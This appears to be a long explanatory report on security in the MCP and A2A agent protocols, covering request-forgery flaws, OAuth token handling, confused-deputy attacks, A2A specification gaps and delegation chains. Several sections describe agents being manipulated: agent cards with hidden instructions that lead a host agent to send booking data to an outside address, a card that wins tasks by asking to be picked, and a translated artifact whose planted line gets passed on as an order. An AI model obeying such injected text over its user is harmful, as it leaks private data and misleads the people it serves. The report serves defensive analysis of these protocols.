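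In May, Syed had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no common code or owner would all produce it. In October, he wrote that the reports had made this more than a guess. The prediction came true, but it was a fairly safe one. CloudSEK cites a BlueRock Security analysis that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable to request forgery. At that rate, someone would need to check only about 14 random servers to find five with the flaw.

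The JPMorgan case is better evidence of a common cause than the total. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's address, so the flaw did not come from the original code. Syed's draft suggests that such flaws arise because servers tend to treat a tool call as coming from an authorised application that has vetted the inputs, when a language model wrote those inputs and may have been following a stranger's text.

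A binding rule in MCP might persuade more developers to check addresses, but they could still do it badly. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) described the same type of flaw in another server, mcp-fetch-server, with a severity of 9.2. The fault was in the functions meant to validate addresses. OffSeq knew of no attacks that exploited it.

Syed connects these flaws to "a new attack class" that his May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, proposes. In such an attack, the attacker enters through one protocol and exploits trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. For example, injected text might lead an agent to misuse an MCP tool and then hand a task to a second agent over A2A.

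Other researchers had already described much of this. In March, Schneider's *AI agents as attack pivots* (2026) described agents as bridges between previously isolated systems and noted that several security frameworks recognised the pattern. Security specialists also treat request forgery as familiar. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* counts it among "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging", and PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* notes that an MCP server is a web API with the same weaknesses as any other. Syed's June draft makes more modest claims than the preprint. It calls pivoting a "lateral-movement pattern", using the standard term for an attacker's spread from one system to another, and acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP.

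The step from one protocol to another may be new, but the five repairs are not evidence for it, because each concerned request forgery in an MCP server. The known defences against request forgery apply whatever the larger pattern is called.

### The odds with five or fifty connections

Suppose each server an agent uses has a 1% chance of being compromised in some period, and that the servers fail independently. The 1% is only an illustration. Each server then has a 99% chance of staying safe, and the chance that all n of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore:

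1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 4.9% for five servers and 39.5% for fifty.

Shared code breaks the assumption of independence. In the extreme case, all fifty servers depend on one component with a 1% chance of compromise and have no other weaknesses. Each server still has a 1% chance of being compromised, but all fifty would be compromised together or not at all. In an intermediate case, each server has a 0.5% chance of being compromised through its own code, and there is a further 0.5% chance that a shared component is compromised, which would compromise all fifty.

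| Outcome | Independent servers | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 5 compromised | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| At least one of 50 compromised | 39.5% | 22.6% | 1% |
| All 50 compromised | practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |

The average number of compromised servers out of fifty is about 0.5 in every column. Sharing makes compromises less frequent, but each one affects far more servers at once. This may be a good tradeoff for a user with fifty connections, since a single hostile server can already misdirect tools that belong to the others. It looks worse for a whole industry, because thousands of companies could need emergency repairs in the same week.

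The table also keeps the chance of compromise at 1% for shared code, which probably understates the risk. Attackers gain more from a flaw that works against fifty servers than from a flaw in one, so they will presumably search harder for it. Even so, the shared component's chance of compromise would have to rise from 1% to 39.5% before a user with fifty connections was as likely to be affected as with fifty independent servers.

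The five request-forgery cases also complicate the independent column, because servers with no common code can still have the same flaw. An attacker who knows this type of flaw can look for it everywhere, but still has to find each vulnerable server and adapt the attack to it.

### Monoculture and repair

Security researchers call heavy reliance on one component a software monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. They argue that variety limits the damage from any one flaw. The usual reply is that a widely used component gets more scrutiny, and that its maintainers can fix a flaw once for everyone. OX Security uses both arguments, criticising MCP because one design decision exposes so many products and recommending a single change to the kits because it would protect just as many.

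MCP servers vary, but they still contain ordinary mistakes. Divya (2026) reports 253 verified flaws in 118 servers in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*. Akamai found familiar types of flaws in three database servers, for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS, including missing login checks and database commands built from unchecked input. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Each project had to make its own repair, so in such cases a well-tested shared component would have saved work and probably prevented some of the flaws.

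Shared components can also change quickly. MCP's July 2026 revision was its largest so far, and Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four main kits supported it by the end of the first day. Kale also warns that the revision moves some security enforcement from the protocol to developers, who may take much longer to adapt.

Repairs often depend on those developers too. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript kit, along with corrected versions. Cornelißen (2026) found in *MCP-SDK* that for three of the five, the update has no effect until developers also change their own code or settings. One of these three flaws let a server send one client's responses to another. Another let a server accept tokens issued for a different service. Servers that run only on the user's machine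 through stdio were not affected.

The record for OX's ten cases is also mixed. OX listed three as patched, six as reported and one as having only a warning. OX's researchers told ITPro that they had gone through more than 30 disclosure processes and helped to patch numerous projects, which is slower than repairing the kit once. Older servers are probably worse off. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that they may not have kept up, and the many abandoned servers that the NSA mentions have nobody to install a fix.

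The reply to the monoculture argument depends on how quickly working servers install available fixes, which none of these figures measures. The figures do suggest that the reply holds when the kit itself contains the whole fault, as appears to be the case with the Python credential flaw, because one release can then repair every server that installs it. When the kit leaves the safe choice to the developer, as with the stdio commands and three of the TypeScript flaws, the weakness spreads through the shared code but each server has to be repaired separately. Maintainers could make more of the safe choices automatic, but this would break some servers that rely on the old behaviour.

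## How permissions travel with a request

An agent that reads a user's email usually does so with the user's authority. It holds a credential that the user obtained for it, and a server that receives the credential treats the request much as if the user had made it.

An MCP server that runs on the user's machine through stdio takes its credentials from that machine's settings. MCP uses OAuth for servers on the web. The OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. The NSA noted in May 2026 that MCP left the renewal and revocation of tokens to implementers, so a stolen token may keep working for a long time.

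### An OAuth grant step by step

Suppose a singer asks an assistant to find a recording in a choir's online archive, which has an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the exchange currently works. The client, the part of the assistant that talks to MCP servers, first sends a request without a token. The archive rejects it and returns the address of a document that names its authorization server, the service that logs users in and issues tokens. The choir may run this service itself or use an outside company's. The client fetches the authorization server's description, records the server's name and identifies itself to the server.

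The client then opens the authorization server's login page in the singer's browser. The link contains the archive's address, the permissions the client is requesting (called scopes) and a scrambled version of a secret the client has just generated. The singer logs in on that page and approves the request, so the password never reaches the assistant. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code and, ideally, the server's own name. The client compares this name with the one it recorded, then exchanges the code for an access token. The exchange also requires the original secret, so a thief who had copied only the code could not redeem it. From then on, the client attaches the token to every request.

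Each party can verify only part of the arrangement:

| Party | Can check | Cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The client's stated name, the scopes and the address that will receive the code | What the client will later do with the token |
| Client | That the code came from the expected authorization server, if the response names one | Whether the MCP server is honest |
| Authorization server | The user's login, and that whoever redeems the code also started the exchange | Which program on the user's machine receives the code |
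| MCP server | That the token is valid, covers the operation and is meant for this server | Why the agent made the request |

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate permissions and mistakenly uses them for someone who lacks them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen when an MCP server passes requests to another company's service.

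Suppose a scheduling server connects assistants to an outside calendar company. The calendar company identifies the server by one fixed ID, whichever assistant is making the request. When a user connects an assistant and approves the request on the calendar company's consent page, the company sets a cookie in the user's browser to record that the user has approved the scheduling server.

Later, an attacker registers a program with the scheduling server, which accepts registrations from anyone. The attacker gives their own site as the return address and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent page. It sends a code to the scheduling server, which issues its own code and sends it to the attacker's site. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can now use the calendar as the user.

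The calendar company was right that the user had approved the scheduling server, but it could not see that a different program was now behind the request. Only the scheduling server had this information, so the guidance requires such a server to keep its own list of the programs each user has approved and to show its own consent page before it forwards anyone to the calendar company. If the server sets the cookie that tracks the login before the user approves, an attacker can bypass that consent page.

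These protections are mandatory, so a server without them is a faulty implementation. They are easy to get wrong because the developer of a small scheduling tool, for example, has to build a consent system that most people would expect the calendar company to provide.

### Passed-on tokens and broad scopes

MCP forbids token passthrough, a simpler design in which the client gives the scheduling server a token for the calendar company and the server forwards it. The scheduling server's requests could then appear in the calendar company's logs as someone else's, and limits that depend on knowing the caller might stop working. A server that accepts tokens meant for other services also gives thieves more places to use a stolen one. One of the October flaws in the TypeScript kit had this effect.

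A server can avoid the problem by accepting only tokens issued for itself and holding a separate token for the calendar company. Someone who steals a scheduling token can then misuse the scheduling server, but cannot use the token to access the calendar directly.

What a thief can do with a stolen token also depends on its scopes. The NSA criticises the GitHub server for taking blanket access to act for the user across public and private repositories, when a task might need only one of them. MCP's guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for more when the user attempts something that requires them.

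Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a client can end up with more permissions than a request needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. The guidance's reason is that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes a specialised server needs. This works if the list is short, but the same guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. When a client returns for a new scope, it should also request the old ones again so that the user doesn't lose permissions. A token's permissions will therefore tend to grow over a long period of use unless somebody removes some.

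### Five editions of the rules

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. Developers could add their own login, but clients had no standard way to use it.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for March 2025 lists a "comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1" as its first major change. A server could now reject unauthorized requests in a way that any conforming client could interpret. But the MCP server still had to log users in and issue the tokens. Clients also did not yet have to state which server a token was for, so a malicious server could try to obtain a token that worked on another server.

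The June 2025 revision addressed both problems. It moved logins and tokens to a dedicated authorization server (Parecki, 2025). It also required resource indicators, with the stated aim of preventing malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In the example above, the resource indicator is the archive's address, which the client has to send both when it asks for approval and when it redeems the code. If the archive were malicious and tried to use the token at the choir's bank, the bank could see that the token was meant for a different server.

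This protection depends on the authorization server supporting the indicator and the receiving server checking whom the token is for. Clients must send the indicator even to authorization servers that do not support it, and those servers may issue a token without the restriction. The June design also created a new way to attack clients, because a client now fetches addresses that an MCP server gives it. A malicious server can use the same kind of request forgery that affected the five organisations by supplying an address inside the client's own network. The guidance requires clients that run on servers to consider this risk, but most of the specific defences are only recommended.

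In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added client ID metadata documents as a recommended way for clients to identify themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the older method, dynamic registration, a program could register on the spot and describe itself as it liked. With a metadata document, the client's ID is a web address from which the authorization server fetches the client's description, including its permitted return addresses. An impostor can no longer simply adopt a well-known app's name, because the app's maker controls the domain.

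Anyone can still publish a document on a new domain, though authorization servers may restrict which domains they accept. Desktop apps pose a harder problem because they usually receive the code at "localhost", the address for the user's own machine, and the document doesn't show which local program is listening there. A malicious program can present the real app's document and collect the code, while the user sees the real app's name. The July 2026 security rules from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project require authorization servers to display the return address and recommend an extra warning for localhost. The warning may not help much, since the real app would trigger it too.

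The November change also made another attack harder to prevent. An assistant with many connections deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker might run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send it a code that an honest authorization server issued. The client's secret gives no protection, because the client sends it to the attacker along with the code. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) describes two defences in OAuth. The client can use a different return address for each authorization server, or the authorization server can put its name in the response. A fixed metadata document can't list a separate return address for every server the client might connect to, so only the second defence remained.

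The July 2026 revision adopted it, though less strictly than some summaries suggest. Dhamsania writes that clients must now validate the issuer, meaning the authorization server's name, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires this only if the response contains one, and authorization servers only SHOULD include it. A client must also reject a response without a name if the authorization server has advertised that it sends one. If the server neither advertises nor sends its name, the client proceeds as before, and a mix-up attack on that server's codes can still work. This gap is deliberate. Lauber chose the weaker rule for compatibility, because many existing authorization servers do not send their names. The project expects to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a later revision.

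The same revision forbids clients to reuse their registered credentials with a different authorization server, and it marks dynamic registration for removal.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that the July changes introduce no new authorization concepts and apply practices that OAuth users have followed for years. If so, some of the exposure was avoidable. The standards for resource indicators and issuer names date from 2020 and 2022, so MCP could have required both from the start. The argument is weaker for metadata documents, whose specification is still a draft.

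Authorization is optional in all five editions of the specification, and web servers that support it SHOULD follow the official rules but are not strictly required to. Some servers, such as one that reports the weather, do not need authorization, but a server that gives out private records without a login also conforms to the specification.

### Life without sessions

Until July 2026, a client connected to a server with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID for the client to repeat in later requests. The July revision removed both. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, including the token if the server requires one. A server that has to keep track of something between requests gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary input.

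The maintainers made this change mainly for practical reasons. Large services spread their traffic over many machines, and the Model Context Protocol proposal to drop the handshake explains that a session tied each client to the machine that started it. If that machine failed, the session was lost. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) adds that the meaning of a session varied between applications. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one until the user closed them, and web applications typically started one per page load. A developer who stored a shopping basket in the session couldn't know whether it would last for one call or be shared by every conversation in the window.

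Alexander also rejected the compromise of making sessions optional. Tool lists could differ between sessions, so a client had to fetch every list again for each new session, even from servers that never changed theirs. An assistant that starts twenty helper agents, each using the same ten servers, would make 200 such requests. If lists no longer depended on the session, ten could be enough.

Some of the security effects are clearly good. Alexander reports that the official Python kit routed requests by session ID without checking that the same user was sending them. Anyone else with a login who obtained the ID could take over the session. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a related hazard, in which two conversations shared stored data through one server and instructions from one influenced the other. The new rules also allow a server to ask the user a question only while it is working on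 a request from the client. The Model Context Protocol project says prompts therefore no longer come "out of nowhere".

Handles can leak because they appear in the conversation, and people copy conversations into emails and bug reports. Attackers can also guess some handles. If a shop numbers its baskets in order and never checks who owns them, a customer with basket 1042 can open basket 1043. MCP's guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends that they store each handle with the user it belongs to. A server without logins has no user to check, so Alexander recommends giving its handles at least 128 random bits and an expiry date. A program that made a billion guesses a second for a year would then have roughly one chance in 10²² of finding a particular handle. If the user pastes a handle into a public chat, anyone who sees it can still use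 it until it expires.

### Who has to do the checking

Critics object that the revision gives server developers too much of this work. Kale warns that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is "a valid credential". The security company Akamai reached a similar view before the release. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) reports Akamai's finding that the new design removes several longstanding risks in the protocol but creates new ones that developers must defend against. Akamai's Maxim Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries are now "entirely dependent" on how developers implement them. The company is also concerned about long-running tasks, because an attacker can start computationally intensive work on a server with one request that takes little computation to send, then disconnect.

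Kale's warning applies in full only to servers that skip the ownership check. If the server checks, a stranger who has read the handle also needs the user's token. Prompt injection could still mislead the user's own agent, which has both the handle and the token.

The critics also overrate the old sessions. In May, before the revision, the NSA pointed out that MCP left it to implementers to decide how to link a session to an identity. The flaw in the Python kit shows what could happen when an implementer didn't make that link. Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, put the criticism more carefully. They write that sessions were not the source of identity in every system, but that any system that checked the user once and then relied on the session now has to check every call. A single task can involve dozens of calls, and they expect teams to fall back on one broad credential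 for everybody if the checks are slow.

Alexander's survey suggests that few servers relied on sessions in this way. It used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP repositories. In 90.0% of them, the server's own code never referred to the session ID. Another 2.5% used it to store application data, and 0.5% tied authentication to it. So the revision probably removed a working protection from very few servers. The survey can't show how many developers will now write handles without an ownership check, which is the more serious part of the criticism.

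### How many servers require a login

There is little evidence on this, although the rules are much debated. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication, but gives no figure. Kale cites a scan by the internet-monitoring company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet in late April 2026, but some of them may refuse callers who have no token. Dhamsania's warning about older servers is plausible, because protocol upgrades tend to spread slowly, but it is not a measurement.

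Surveyors could send each public server a request without a token and count the refusals. They would miss servers on private networks and those that run through stdio, which are not supposed to use MCP's OAuth rules. They would also learn only whether a server requires a token. To test whether it follows the June 2025 rule, they would have to send it a valid token meant for a different service and see whether it accepted the token, which they could hardly do without the owner's permission.

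### What a valid token proves

The GitHub attack, in which a stranger's bug report led an agent to leak private files, could succeed even if every server followed the current rules. The user had approved the agent's access. The token could be fresh, issued for GitHub's server by the right authorization server, and it could cover the private repositories because the user works on them. GitHub's server would receive a properly authorised request to read a file, and nothing in the token would show whether the user or the bug report had prompted it. The agent would then be a confused deputy, even though every step of the OAuth exchange was correct.

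Narrower scopes reduce the damage. A token limited to one public repository could not have exposed the private ones. But a user who wants help with public and private repositories around the same time will have to grant access to both, which is enough for the attack to work.

Nwodo and Garg recognise part of this problem. They argue that role-based permissions define only what someone may do in general, while the server must check whether this agent may take this action on this resource for this user now. They propose checking the relationships between user, agent and resource on every call, including the chain of delegation, which becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. These checks would stop an agent from accessing a repository it has no permission to use, but would not have prevented the GitHub leak if the user and agent had permitted relationships with both repositories.

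The July revision of the Model Context Protocol makes it easier for a server to check what the user wants. The server can answer a tool call with a question and wait for the client to repeat the call with the user's reply. In the protocol's release note, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says its tools will be able to ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. The reply still reaches the server through the client, so the server relies on the client to put the question to a person rather than let the model answer it.

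Large organisations are moving approval further from the action it permits. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now considers stable, a company grants access to MCP servers centrally through its login system. Employees are connected to the servers when they first log in, without approving each one. This lets administrators set one policy for everyone and spares employees a series of consent pages that they might have clicked through without reading. However, an agent can also hold a valid token for a server that its user has never heard of.

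## How agents find one another and pass on work

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) sets the rules for how an assistant delegates part of a user's task to another agent. The assistant describes the work in ordinary language and leaves the other agent to decide how to do it, whereas in a tool call it fills in a few named inputs and receives a result. Version 1.0.0 of A2A came out in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

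### The six stages of a task

The Agentic AI Foundation says that A2A standardises four things: the agent card, the message, the task (a unit of work with an ID and a status) and the artifact (whatever the task produces).

Suppose a gardening club's assistant needs the club newsletter translated into Welsh. In the *discovery* stage, it fetches the agent cards of possible translators. A2A doesn't prescribe how to find the cards, so the assistant may locate them through a standard address on a web domain, a registry or its own settings. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count 14 fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. The assistant's model reads the free text in the name, description and list of skills, and picks an agent.

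In the *authentication* stage, the assistant logs in using a method listed on the card, such as OAuth. The login is tied to the connection rather than the message, and identifies only the two agents at either end.

*Initiation* begins when the assistant sends its request. *Life of a Task*, part of A2A's documentation, explains that the translator can answer at once with a message or open a task. The translator also gives the conversation a context ID, which Microsoft (2026) compares to the ID of a conversation thread. One context can contain many tasks.

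During *execution*, the assistant can ask for updates, keep a stream open, or give the translator an address for notifications. The translator may pause for an *interruption* if it needs a further login or an answer to a question, such as whether the Welsh should be formal. Work resumes when the assistant responds, and the specification doesn't limit the number of interruptions.

A task *terminates* when it is completed, fails, or is cancelled or rejected. An agent may reject a task at the start or, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, later if it finds that it can't or won't continue.

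### Why the remote agent's work stays hidden

The assistant sees the task's status and the finished newsletter, but not which model and tools the translator used or whether the translator passed the work on. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle opaque execution.

This protects trade secrets and private data. *A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also lets a company replace the model behind its agent without breaking its clients' software. Strangers can do business this way because neither needs the other's code. One development team writes in an Agentic AI Foundation article, "You can't import a stranger's agent. You can only call it." The team's customers can add new agents to its product without waiting for a software release.

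A client can't verify what a remote agent does with the data and credentials it receives. Most of this exposure comes from letting an unknown party do the work on its own computers. Requiring agents to disclose their work would be of limited help, because a dishonest agent could invent the record. Disclosure would be more useful with honest agents that make mistakes. For example, an assistant could notice that a translation agent had skipped a page.

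### Eleven gaps in the specification

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the text of the A2A 1.0.0 specification and did not attack any working agents. They used language models to break the specification into 929 statements, of which 283 described a state or a change of state. From these they built a finite-state machine, a map of the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. The final map has 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then searched the map for harmful paths that no rule prevents. A second step tried to refute each finding, and three of the researchers reviewed those that remained.

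The analysis assumed that every party, including the attacker, obeys every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, so the eleven weaknesses it found can't be blamed on developers who skipped a recommendation.

| Stage | Gap | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills on a card | Leaked data, false results |
| Discovery | The rules leave open which signing keys to trust | Leaked data |
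| Initiation | One client can enter another's conversation | Leaked data, false results |
| Execution | Updates can continue after a client loses access | Leaked data |
| Execution | Nothing protects the integrity of a result sent in pieces | False results |
| Execution | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Leaked data, false results |
| Execution | Nobody verifies the address that receives notifications | Leaked data, stalled service |
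| Interruption | A request for a login can widen an agent's permissions | Leaked data, false results |
| Interruption | The user's identity disappears after the first hop | Leaked data |
| Interruption | Agents can wait for one another in a circle | Stalled service |
| Interruption | A paused task never has to time out | Stalled service |

These are gaps in the rules, so a particular product may still be safe if its developer adds an ownership check or a time limit that A2A doesn't require. Lotfi and colleagues did not accept "developers will handle it" as an answer when the specification states a security goal but gives no means of reaching it. That is reasonable for judging a standard, but it makes the eleven findings a poor guide to how many working agents are vulnerable.

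The search produced 17 candidates. The automatic check rejected one, and human reviewers then removed a duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented. That left 11 genuine findings among the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automatic check, a reported precision of 73.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse working alone. Given only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same check.

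The number of gaps the search missed is harder to estimate. Lotfi and colleagues report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%, so recall here can only refer to flaws among the method's own candidates. They also tested the map-building steps on 14 protocols whose states were already known, and recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. The A2A map probably lacks some transitions too, and the search may have missed gaps there.

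The team told A2A's maintainers about the two findings it considered most severe, the open conversations and the lost identity, and proposed fixes. The researchers say they are working with the project's technical steering committee to address the issues in the specification.

For those two findings and the unverified skills, they also built formal models that a computer could search exhaustively. In each model, the search found a sequence of permitted steps that broke the security property, and the proposed repair restored the property. This is good evidence that the rules allow each problem and that the repair would fix it, at least in the simplified version of A2A that the models describe.

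### What a signature on an agent card proves

An agent's maker writes the list of skills on its card, and A2A gives no one else a way to confirm them. In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, a malicious agent advertises expertise in a sensitive field. A client picks the agent for that expertise and sends it confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result. It has followed every rule of the protocol, so the exchange produces no error.

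Signing the card does not prevent this. To sign a card, the publisher puts it into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, and uses a private key to compute a signature. The client verifies the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The check shows that the holder of the key published this exact text, but a card that overstates the agent's abilities would still pass.

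Even confirming who published a card depends on where the client gets the public key. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client can fetch it from a web address given in the signature. If the client trusts any such address, a stranger can sign a card with their own key and the card will pass verification. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore says that operators also need a policy on which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and how to handle revoked keys and cards.

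Inside one company, checking that an agent card is genuine is fairly easy. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an agent card to a business card, since anyone can print one that says "doctor". Red Hat's system, Kagenti, ties each card to the program allowed to serve it. When that program starts, it receives a certificate and uses it to sign the card. Kagenti then checks that the certificate belongs to the expected program, so a copy served by a different program fails. Red Hat acknowledges that an attacker who got into the company's build process could still put an altered card into the genuine program, and is considering signing cards during the build as well.

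A client cannot tell from any of this whether a stranger's agent can do what is listed on its card. Lotfi and colleagues propose that third parties attest to each skill by signing a statement that links it to the agent, the agent's key and a period of validity. Clients would have to check the statement, using keys they already trusted, before delegating a sensitive task.

An attestation would let a client rely on an accountable tester instead of the seller. Somebody would have to run and pay for the tests, though, and new agents would be at a disadvantage until they passed. The attestation also doesn't cover what the agent does later. A translation agent could pass its test in March and start keeping copies of documents in June. Attestations can reduce an open market's exposure to false skill claims but can't remove it.

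### Cards that win tasks or give orders

A false card can attract work without containing anything that looks like a command. *Agent In the Middle*, by LevelBlue's security researchers, describes a test of this with a host agent (the one that deals with the user and chooses helpers) and four dummy agents. One dummy converted currencies. Another had a card containing exaggerated claims that it did everything well and a request to be picked every time. When the tester asked for the dollar value of a pound, the host chose the agent with the exaggerated card, even though its own reasoning described the currency converter as the most appropriate. This was a single demonstration with a simple prompt, so it shows that the trick can work but doesn't measure how often it does.

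In agent card poisoning, an agent's card contains hidden instructions for the host agent. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulation by the test company Keysight, in which a user asks a host agent to book a hotel and supplies payment details. The host has already stored the cards of the available agents and puts them all into its model's context. Instructions hidden in one card cause the model to send the booking data to an outside address before it delegates the booking as usual, and the user gets a normal response. Keysight's host could send data to any web address and run code, so the attack did more damage than it would have against a host that could only delegate. The article gives no success rate.

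Card manipulation is very similar to tool poisoning in MCP. In both cases, a stranger's description of a service enters the same context as the user's private data, and the attack can work without the service running. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues think that eight of their ten types of manipulation apply directly to MCP. Some are subtler than a planted command. For example, a card can list several skills that are harmless separately but give the agent more power when a client uses them together.

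Li and colleagues measured *agent card spoofing*, in which an attacker publishes a near-copy of a genuine card. They gave models one genuine card and ten altered copies, and counted the attack as successful if the model failed to pick out the genuine one. Attacks succeeded 82–83% of the time on average. Choosing at random would fail 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than guessing. This reflects the cards more than the models, because a good copy may contain nothing that reveals it as a copy. A client that knows the right domain or holds the publisher's key can identify the genuine card much more easily.

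Such manipulation still seems to be rare in public. Two reviewers read the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had collected and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, included an instruction for readers to make Einstein their top recommendation. The reviewers judged only the text, so an agent with a benign card could still behave badly.

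The same study tested whether a separate language model, with no tools or memory, could screen cards before the client's own model read them. The test used real cards, 600 with an attack added and 60 unchanged. The best screener, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one of the unchanged cards. The worst, Mistral Nemo, detected 33.7%.

The models performed less well on the cards as published. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 129 benign cards, so an operator who rejected everything it flagged would lose nearly half of the legitimate agents.

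### Conversations that belong to nobody

A2A requires servers to check that a client is authorised to use a task, but it has no equivalent rule for the context that groups tasks together. Lotfi and colleagues describe how this can let information pass between clients. Suppose two clubs use the same translation agent, which stores each club's earlier newsletters and preferences. If the second club learns the first club's context ID, it can start a new task in that context. The agent may then use the first club's history in its answer, and may also use the second club's messages when it next works for the first.

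The attacker must be an authenticated client and know the context ID. Some systems limit what an attacker can do with a leaked ID. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that passes on requests) creates its own context ID, so an ID taken from one link in a chain belongs only to that link.

Lotfi and colleagues present the finding as new, but a developer had reported it six months earlier. In March 2026, amit-raut wrote in *fix(security)* that version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python kit had the problem, and offered code that let a server record who had started each context. This is one of the few gaps on the list that have been reported in actual software as well as argued from the specification.

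The kit's maintainers declined to impose a rule. One replied that A2A does not restrict a context to one user and that "the authorization model for a context is entirely up to the agent developer". Another added that version 1.0 of the kit records who owns each task, because it stores tasks, but that it stores nothing by context. An agent that keeps a history can see who is calling and can separate the users itself. However, the same maintainer had just corrected some bad patterns in the project's own sample code, so other developers have probably made similar mistakes.

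The maintainers are right that a kit can't protect a history it doesn't store, but the specification could require servers to protect it. Lotfi and colleagues propose that servers tie each context to its creator and reject anyone the creator has not authorised, which would still allow shared conversations. MCP already has a similar rule for the handles that replaced its sessions. This exposure therefore comes from A2A's design, and fixing it would not make the market less open.

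amit-raut's other complaint was that the kit sent requests to whatever address an agent card contained, including addresses inside the client's own network. The maintainers answered that some companies run agents at internal addresses for good reasons, and that developers must decide which cards to trust. They moved the proposal to a separate discussion. It is the same request forgery that affected MCP servers, with an agent card supplying the address.

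### The user's identity after the first hop

A2A identifies only the agents at either end of a connection. Suppose the editor of a gardening club's newsletter asks the club's assistant for an illustrated issue. The assistant delegates the work to a layout agent, which delegates the pictures to a picture agent. The layout agent can identify the club's assistant, but the picture agent can identify only the layout agent, and the protocol gives it no information about the editor.

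The picture agent now needs a login for a paid photo library, so it marks its task as requiring authentication. The layout agent passes this request to the club's assistant, which passes it to the editor. The editor sees a request from a familiar assistant, but can't see which agent needs the login or how many others are involved. The editor obtains a credential outside A2A, and it goes back through the layout agent. If the layout agent is malicious, it can keep the credential and reuse it. The photo library receives no information about the chain of agents, so it has no way to detect this either.

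A2A has a task status for when an agent needs authority it does not have, but nothing that identifies who is asking for that authority or on whose behalf. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity tools for agents, slightly overstates the gap in A2A when it writes that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what happens in this situation.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that travels with the task and names the original user and each agent in the chain. OAuth has had a standard for exchanging such tokens since 2020. They also propose restricting each credential to one service and tying it to the key of the agent that needs it, so that the layout agent could carry the photo library's credential but not use it. Because every agent in the chain has to take part, they argue that A2A itself should require this.

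Some companies may object to a list of every agent in the chain, because it would reveal subcontractors that opaque execution now lets them hide. The token could perhaps name only the user and the agent that needs the login, but then nobody could check the agents in between.

Lotfi and colleagues base their finding on the specification and a formal model, not on stealing a credential from a working chain of agents. A company that already passes identity tokens between its own agents may not have the problem. Where the problem does exist, a fix is available that would not exclude anyone who supported it, so this too is a matter of design. The fix has the same limit as a valid token in MCP, because a record that the editor started the chain doesn't show that the editor wanted photographs from that library.

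### When one agent's output becomes another's instruction

Suppose the Welsh translation comes back with an extra line asking assistants to thank the translator in every future issue. The club's assistant receives this line as part of an artifact, which it should treat as data. If its model follows the line instead, it may pass the request on to the layout agent. The request gains authority by passing through the assistant, because the layout agent is supposed to carry out instructions from this authenticated client and can't tell that the request came from the translator.

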